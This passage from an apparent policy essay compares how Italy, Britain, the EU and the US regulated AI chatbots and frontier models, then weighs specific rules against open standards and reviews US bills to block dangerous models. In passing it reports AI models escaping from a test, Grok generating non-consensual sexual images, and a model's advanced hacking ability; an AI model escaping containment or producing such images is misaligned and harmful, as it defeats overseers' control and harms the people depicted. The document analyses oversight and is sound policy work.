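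The result is section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. The section itself places no duty on chatbot companies, but the regulations can make companies assess risks and remove illegal material, give Ofcom the power to demand information and impose fines, and cover services based abroad. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Wiggin notes that the Act also makes it an offence to supply tools that make fake intimate images, or chatbots that produce certain prohibited content.

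This power is unusually wide. Ministers may change almost any provision of a statute that took years to negotiate. But Parliament barred the regulations from altering the Online Safety Act's definition of harm and required them to concern illegal content or crime. They could not stop a companion chatbot from pleading with a lonely man to keep talking, because that is not illegal.

Ministers have not used the power yet. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation, running until late January 2027, on which chatbots to include (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Reuters also reported the plan in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026).

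The delay is easy to measure from Ofcom's first contact with X on 5 January 2026:

| Event | Time since first contact |
|---|---|
| Ofcom says that it cannot investigate the standalone service | 4 weeks |
| Prime minister promises to close the gap | 6 weeks |
| Government begins consulting on the new duties | 11 months |
| Consultation closes | More than a year |

Macfarlanes wrote in February that the loophole had been "identified and addressed in weeks". Ministers made the promise within weeks, but Ofcom still lacks the power. If the government waits for the consultation to end, as governments normally do, the loophole will stay open for over a year after the scandal.

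Progress was also slow where Ofcom clearly had the power to act. Its investigation of X was still undecided in October. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content despite moderation speed* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom had just begun deciding whether X had broken the law. Citing Reuters, it adds that Grok had still produced sexualised images when users said outright that the people in them had not consented. X had meanwhile placed new restrictions on Grok and blocked pornography for users who had not verified their age. As in Italy, the company changed its product long before any final decision.

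### The European Union's ban

In response to the same scandal, the European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026 under the EU's law on online platforms. In July, the EU legislature amended the AI Act to ban tools that make intimate images without consent. The ban applies from December 2026, about eleven months after the first reports, whereas Britain by then had a ministerial power and a consultation.

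The EU happened to be amending the AI Act already for other reasons, so it could add the ban to the same text. A ban on a particular kind of tool is also quicker to write than duties for every chatbot. Under the ban, companies know exactly what they may not sell, whereas British companies do not yet know what the regulations will require. But the British power also applies to other illegal content, such as terrorist material, which the EU's new ban does not cover. The ban also depends on national authorities, many of which were not ready in August.

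### Export controls on Claude

American export controls are meant to keep weapons, and civilian goods with military uses, away from adversaries. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require companies to get a licence before sending controlled items abroad. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also tell a single company by letter that certain exports need a licence. In August 2022 it used such letters to restrict sales of Nvidia's and AMD's most advanced AI chips to China, and it published a general rule two months later.

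On 12 June 2026 the department used export control law to require licences for foreign access to the two most advanced Claude models that Anthropic offered. The company withdrew both. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

It is doubtful whether the law covers such access. The 2018 Act defines an export mainly as sending an item out of the United States. When someone in Toronto asks Claude a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. The department itself advised in 2009 that a company renting out computing power over the internet was not exporting anything to its customers. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been little needed if existing law already covered it. The Senate never passed the bill.

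A narrower argument would treat particular answers as exports. Export rules already cover some hacking software and the technology behind it, so a model that writes working attack code for a foreign user may be exporting that code. This argument fits the statute better, but it would justify controls only on such answers, not on harmless foreign uses such as a Canadian checking her spelling with Claude.

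The Act also defines an export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A company can block foreign internet addresses, but it cannot easily tell which users inside the country are foreign. This may be why a licence requirement for foreigners led Anthropic to withdraw the models.

The government had a serious security argument. In April, Anthropic had limited access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less sure that the model was better in practice at finding them. If a hostile state used such a model to break into a power company, withdrawing the model a month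 later would not undo the damage. No statute gave any American agency the job of checking a model before release, and an ordinary rule would have taken months. A licence requirement is also milder than a ban, at least on paper, because the government can approve the users it trusts.

That argument supports a short emergency measure better than it supports the way the department acted. The department imposed the controls without interagency review. The Defense, State and Energy departments can examine ordinary export licence applications and object to them, and their specialists might have helped to judge how dangerous the models were. Companies also cannot easily challenge such controls in court. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review, so Anthropic would probably have had to show that the department had exceeded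 its legal authority or violated the Constitution. It could have invoked the major questions doctrine, but 18 days is too short for courts to settle such a point.

The quick reversal may mean that the department found the risk smaller than it had feared, or that it got what it wanted. Either way, the reversal left the legal question open, and the department could try again with another company.

An executive order issued in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system.

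One short-lived control and one request are too little to call a system, and nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed out of fear. Still, OpenAI had a good reason to agree after seeing Anthropic lose its two best products for 18 days. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how voluntary it is.

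### What each approach cost

| | Italy | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or risk | Data leak, training on personal data, false statements, no age checks | Sexual images of real people | Foreign use of dangerous abilities |
| Power used | Emergency limit on data processing | None by Ofcom against the standalone service; privacy inquiry by the ICO | Licence requirement under export law |
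| Speed | 10 days after the leak | 4 weeks to announce the gap; over a year to fill it | 18 days from start to finish |
| Main reason given or available | Broad privacy principles | The Act covers sharing and searching, not private creation | National security |
| Result | Product changes within a month; fine annulled over jurisdiction | New ministerial power, not yet used | Models withdrawn and restored; legality unsettled |

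Italian users, including people who relied on ChatGPT for work and did not object to how OpenAI had trained it, lost access for about four weeks. The longer-lasting harm was legal uncertainty. After three years of proceedings, neither OpenAI nor its competitors have a ruling on whether the training was lawful, and Italian taxpayers have paid for an investigation that another authority may have to repeat. The emergency order was still worthwhile, because it brought benefits within weeks that did not depend on the fine, and because OpenAI could have challenged it in court at the time but chose to negotiate.

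In Britain, the women and children in the images suffered because of Ofcom's restraint. Ofcom reduced the harm by publicly explaining the gap in its powers, precisely enough for the government to respond within two weeks, and by working with a regulator whose law was broader. It also avoided a fight over its mandate that it would probably have lost, and that could have delayed its stronger case against X. But it could not order a temporary halt to the standalone service while Parliament decided what to do, a kind of power the Garante had.

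The Commerce Department took the most forceful action and had the weakest legal basis for it. This directly harmed Anthropic and its customers. It may also harm other companies later, because a supervisor that has used a doubtful power once can pressure them just by hinting that it might use it again. Dutch banks faced similar pressure from their supervisor, but their licences at least had a basis in statute, and a bank that lost its licence could ask a judge to restore it.

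## Choosing between specific rules and open standards for AI

The Garante and the Commerce Department dealt with AI under laws that legislators had written for something else. A legislature that writes a law for AI has to decide how much to specify in the text. It can list the conduct it forbids, or it can adopt a general clause, which lawyers and economists often call a "standard", and leave an AI supervisor to apply it.

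*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, compares the costs of the two approaches and treats timing as the main difference. Under a rule, someone works out what the law requires before people act, while under a standard a judge or regulator does so afterwards. Setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour takes some research, but a police officer can then enforce it with a radar gun. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed takes no research to write, but a judge has to consider the road, the weather and the traffic in every case. Doing the research once makes sense because millions of people drive every day.

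### When a specific rule pays for itself

Suppose a rule costs R more to write than a general clause. Each case then costs r under the rule and s under the general clause, including what the company spends on legal advice. The total cost of n cases is R + rn with the rule and sn with the general clause, so the rule is cheaper when

n > R/(s − r)

Suppose it costs £3 million to research and write a rule listing the tactics that a companion chatbot may not use on a user who wants to leave. Each case under this rule would cost £20,000, because an inspector only has to compare the messages with the list. A case under a ban on "unfair" messages would cost £80,000, because both sides need experts. The rule would save £60,000 per case, so it would become cheaper overall after 50 cases.

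| Number of cases | Total cost with the rule | Total cost with the general clause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | £3.4 million | £1.6 million |
| 50 | £4 million | £4 million |
| 100 | £5 million | £8 million |

AI changes this calculation because a rule may go out of date before it reaches 50 cases. At 20 cases a year, the rule has to last two and a half years. If companies switch from text to voice after two years and the list no longer fits, the rule will have cost £3.8 million for 40 cases that the general clause would have handled for £3.2 million.

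People also suffer harm while officials write the rule. Suppose writing it takes 18 months, during which a supervisor with a general clause could have prevented £2 million of harm a year. The delay adds £3 million to the cost of the rule and raises the break-even point to 100 cases, or five years' worth.

Two other effects favour the rule. First, AI products can reach millions of users within months, and at 100 cases a year even a short-lived rule could pay for itself. Second, supervisors may make more mistakes under the general clause. If it leads to one extra wrong decision in every 20 cases, and each mistake costs £1 million because it removes a useful product, the average case costs £50,000 more than under the rule. Ignoring the harm from delay, the rule then pays for itself after about 27 cases.

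A legislature can start with a general clause, let the supervisor decide the first cases, and write a specific rule when the same problem keeps coming back. This avoids most of the harm from delay, and the rule should take less work to write because somebody has already studied the problem. Kaplow also pointed out that a decision under a standard can serve as a rule for similar cases later.

The formula leaves out who has the right to decide. A general clause might be a cheaper way to decide whether adults may have romantic relationships with chatbots, but many people would still want their parliament to make that decision.

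### Principles-based regulation

Regulators have a lot of experience with broad requirements. Under principles-based regulation, they state principles such as treating customers fairly and leave firms to work out how to comply. Goal-based regulation is similar, but regulators set a result for firms to achieve.

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues apply this idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They contrast the principle that AI systems should be safe and secure with a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities using a particular protocol. The rule is easier to enforce, but it can soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and urgently building the regulator's capacity. They think the approach should probably become more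 rule-based over time.

Their advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. If any of these stops being true, the argument for a principle gets weaker. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to signs of agreement that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, documents explaining how they manage serious risks. A law could now include a specific rule requiring publication, even if nobody is ready to write one on what makes a framework good enough.

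In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), the British legal scholar Julia Black identified several paradoxes. Principles are supposed to let firms choose how to comply, but a nervous firm may copy its competitors or choose the most cautious interpretation. Principles are also credible only if they are enforced, but if the regulator enforces them too harshly, firms will demand detailed rules again. British banks' long campaign against the Financial Ombudsman Service's freedom to decide what is fair fits this pattern quite well.

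Black also noticed that principles can help a regulator and a firm trust each other, but only work well if some trust already exists. After the financial crisis, Hector Sants, the head of Britain's Financial Services Authority, said that a principles-based approach did not work with people who had no principles. AI companies have billions of pounds at stake, so a supervisor would be unwise to assume that they all share its aims.

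Newer research is more encouraging. GOBAREG's *Masterclass #3 Dialogue group for inspectorates and enforcers* (2025) presents early results from a project led by the University of Antwerp. Organisations in a pilot of goal-based regulation reported better compliance, more innovation and less regulatory burden than organisations outside it. They also found the rules clearer, even though they had more freedom. In a wider analysis, organisations that reported better compliance tended to see the rules as both clear and flexible.

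This contradicts the usual assumption that firms have to give up certainty to gain freedom. Kalderimis and colleagues similarly treat certainty as a goal of regulation and discretion as one of several tools, one that can sometimes increase certainty. A vague duty with good published guidance may be easier to follow than 200 pages of rules with many exceptions. But the GOBAREG results come from surveys of people's perceptions and do not prove that freedom caused the better compliance. The researchers also stress that goal-based regulation does not suit every sector.

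At the same event, Marieke van Genugten of Radboud University discussed research on the Dutch education inspectorate, which had replaced detailed indicators with a few core points. She and her colleagues held ten sessions with 79 people from education. Some said they now talked more openly with inspectors about their weaknesses. One said the old checklists had made staff insecure, so they produced a lot of paperwork to protect themselves. But schools usually want to teach better, and an AI company may have much less to gain from telling a supervisor what is wrong with its product.

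### The case for open authority

Supporters of open authority argue that nobody can list all the harms of AI in advance, that legislatures are too slow to add new ones to the law, and that supervisors can judge new cases well. They conclude that a supervisor should have a general clause and the freedom to apply it.

Legislators cannot list everything. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, says he thinks that writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged won't work because AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He is right about the difficulty, though he has an alternative he prefers, a market of independent verifiers.

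Still, legislators have named quite a few AI harms, such as fake intimate images and chatbots that make children feel guilty about leaving. Often they can name a harm but can't say what precaution would prevent it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test. Laws against breaking into other people's computers already existed, but they did not specify how to contain a model. The first premise therefore supports leaving the means of prevention open more than it supports letting the supervisor decide what counts as harm.

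The second premise describes the US Congress fairly well. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. There is a little evidence against the premise. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises two representatives for turning part of a 269-page discussion draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in seven weeks. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one, and Congress had still not passed this one by early December.

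The EU was faster when it banned tools that make intimate images without consent. Supervisors can be slow too, as the Garante was in fining OpenAI. *Bending the Rules* (Seidenfeld, 1999) cites an American energy regulator whose rules for sharing out natural gas during a shortage took effect only after it ended. A general clause saves time only if the supervisor has the staff to use it promptly.

The premise that supervisors judge new AI cases well has the least evidence. The Indian experiment with factory inspections tested a much narrower kind of judgement. The Commerce Department soon withdrew its controls on Claude, and the FTC reversed its order against Rytr. These reversals give little reason for confidence in supervisors' judgement, though neither proves that the first decision was wrong.

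Capacity is a large part of the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to make companies pass a federal assessment before they release a model. The assessment would involve CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. The institute warns that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools.

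The institute counts about five frontier companies. If, for illustration, each releases six models a year and a review takes four specialists two months, CAISI needs at least five teams, or 20 specialists, and more if several companies release models in the same month. A government could feasibly find 20 specialists, but the same five companies would want to hire them too.

### The case against open authority

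Opponents of a general clause argue that companies cannot plan around it, that officials can apply it arbitrarily, and that the people with the expertise to apply it work for the companies.

Seidenfeld explains how uncertainty discourages useful investment. If investors fear that a regulator will ban a product, they demand a higher return, and some projects are no longer worth starting. A rule also settles an issue once, so a company does not have to argue it again in every case.

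The problem is worse for small companies. Suppose a start-up with eight employees wants to know whether its chatbot may say "I'll miss you" at the end of a conversation. A large competitor can ask its legal department and absorb a fine if the answer is wrong, while the start-up may have to guess. This is consistent with the GOBAREG results, in which organisations that thought they had enough money, staff and information also found the rules clearer. But the start-up mostly lacks guidance, and a supervisor could publish a page of examples without waiting for a new law.

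Officials can be arbitrary, as Busisiwe Mkhwebane was in South Africa when she tried to rewrite the central bank's mandate. Short's study of American agencies suggests that most are much more restrained, at least when they write decisions that a court may read. Specific rules do not remove the danger, because officials still choose which companies to pursue. The risk of arbitrariness is therefore a stronger objection to secret or unreviewable decisions than to general clauses themselves.

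Supporters and opponents of principles both argue from the fact that companies know the most about AI. Schuett and colleagues see it as a reason for principles, since developers can find better precautions than a regulator could prescribe. Opponents reply that a supervisor who cannot judge a precaution will have to believe whatever the developer says about it. They are right about the danger, but specific rules would not solve it, because a supervisor without expertise would have to ask the companies what the rules should contain.

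Each side is therefore partly right, and how much freedom a supervisor should have depends on the requirement. A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days can be a specific rule from the start. A duty to keep a model from helping criminals break into hospitals has to be more open, because the best precautions may change within a year. Both kinds of duty need a supervisor that can run its own tests.

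### Safeguards and what they cost in speed

Kalderimis and colleagues quote Black, who calls the idea of fully managing discretion "ambitious, if not misguided". But she also expects officials to act proportionately, consistently and transparently. A legislature can turn these expectations into duties, though each one takes some time.

The most useful safeguard for companies is a published test of what the supervisor must show before it acts. It reduces the uncertainty that worries investors and makes it harder for the supervisor to treat similar companies differently. Congress gave the FTC such a test for unfairness. Writing one may take months, but the supervisor can do most of the work before a crisis. A good test may also speed up decisions because staff know which evidence to collect. The main drawback is that a company can design a product to fall just outside the test.

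Written reasons help courts and the public spot decisions the supervisor made for the wrong motives. Seidenfeld worries that interest groups may dominate an agency, that politicians may influence it improperly, or that officials may follow their own peculiar values. He considers court review of an agency's reasoning an important protection against all three. But he also reports other scholars' complaint that exacting courts make agencies spend far too long on each decision. In an emergency, the supervisor could give two pages of reasons with the order and a full explanation a few weeks later. If the details would help hackers, it could share them only with the company and the court.

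An emergency order should also have an expiry date, so that a hurried decision does not become permanent just because nobody reviewed it. The drawbacks come later, when the supervisor must spend time renewing the order and a company may try to wait it out instead of fixing the problem.

Consultation is the slowest safeguard. It lets the supervisor learn what it has overlooked, such as disabled users who depend on the product it wants to restrict. A proper consultation takes weeks or months, which is too long if someone is about to use a model to attack a power grid, but the supervisor can act first and consult afterwards. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can do this with financial products. In November 2019 it announced a temporary ban on marketing speculative mini-bonds, a risky investment, to ordinary savers. The ban started in January 2020 and could last up to 12 months. The authority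 consulted during that time and then made the ban permanent.

A fast appeal lets a judge review an unlawful order before it does its damage. An ordinary lawsuit would have been too slow to help Anthropic. An appeal doesn't have to slow the supervisor down if the order stays in force while the court considers it, as an order under Article 82 does during the Commission's review. But lawyers and technical staff will have to spend their first days preparing for court instead of examining the model.

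Judges may also be reluctant to disagree with the government when it cites national security. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court accepted the Pentagon's reasons for excluding Claude from its supply chain. That case concerned the government's own purchases, over which it has more freedom than when it stops a company from selling to others. Still, a right of appeal offers little protection if the judges have no independent expert to help them assess a claim about a model.

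Published reasons and appeals do not help if the supervisor never issues an order. A phone call suggesting that a company delay its launch may have the same effect as an order. A law could require officials to record every request to change or delay a product, state whether compliance is voluntary, and publish the record after, say, six months. This would limit a supervisor's ability to get something it cannot legally order by threatening to use its powers. Keeping the record would take a few minutes per request, but it might make companies less willing to discuss problems informally, and some problems would then take longer to solve.

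A supervisor should also have to tell the legislature when it finds a gap, as Ofcom did over Grok. Otherwise a temporary solution can become policy without a vote, or a cautious supervisor can leave the problem alone without anybody noticing. Reporting the gap does not delay an order, but the legislature may ignore the report. A deadline for the government to reply would make the report harder to ignore.

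### The American proposals to block dangerous models

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | Power over models | Who would test the models |
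|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (House of Representatives, discussion draft) | The commerce secretary could block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency orders to halt a model | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (House of Representatives, revised version) | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

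Other members of Congress have proposed similar powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A similar draft by Senate negotiators also includes a duty of care for AI companies but would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

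The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three bills in the table, but its timing creates a problem. The commerce secretary would get an emergency power almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes this power as limited to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Until the government's safety standards apply, the secretary would have little other guidance in interpreting those words. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the Commerce Department to publish a short interim test within, for example, 60 days.

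The sponsors promise due process, and they are still inviting comments on the text. An emergency order could include nearly all the safeguards without losing time at the start. Suppose evaluators find in 2028 that a model due for release the next morning can disable hospital computer systems, and that its safeguards are easy to get round. The law could set this timetable:

- **Day 1:** The secretary halts the release and gives the company brief written reasons based on the published test.
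- **Day 5:** A judge hears the company's appeal, with help from an independent expert. The order stays in force.
- **Day 15:** The secretary gives full reasons and invites comments from other agencies, outside researchers and customers.
- **Day 30:** The order expires unless the secretary renews it and answers the main objections.
- **Day 60:** The secretary tells Congress whether the case revealed a gap in the law.

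The numbers are only illustrative. A mistaken order could cost a company a month of sales, but a hospital could lose much more in one day if the secretary had to consult first.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, needs a different safeguard. In a licensing system, the model stays off the market while officials decide, so a supervisor can block it by doing nothing. A company still waiting for an answer needs a deadline for the decision and a right to go to court if the deadline passes, because an expiry date on orders would not help it. Automatic approval after the deadline would protect the company more, but it would be dangerous if the supervisor had too few staff to finish its reviews.

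The independent verifiers in the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts could provide expertise that the government lacks. Their independence would depend on who chooses and pays them. If companies can pick their own verifiers, strict ones may lose customers. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent, given how few frontier companies there are. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have a legal right of access, so they would not need to stay on good terms with a company to see its models. But they would work among its employees every day and might gradually adopt their outlook. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would reduce this risk, though they would need time to learn each company's systems.

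Formal powers to block a model could also increase informal pressure, because companies would have more reason to fear the officials making informal requests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear even which models the administration's unpublished review framework covers. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). If Congress passes one of the bills without requiring a record of informal requests, officials could keep using a private process alongside the public one.

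The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, a power that is hard to justify as an emergency measure. Hashim and colleagues say this power would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Because the Act explicitly mentions such limits, CAISI would have a much stronger defense under the major questions doctrine than an agency relying on the word "safety".

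How fast AI should advance is a question of contested values as well as a technical one. Slower progress might give people time to make the technology safe, but it might also delay new medicines or let another country take the lead. Nobody at CAISI has special authority to decide which matters more. A 30-day halt on one dangerous model need not wait for a public consultation, but a lasting limit on the whole industry should. Congress could also reserve the final vote on such a limit for itself, as the British Parliament did with mitochondrial donation.
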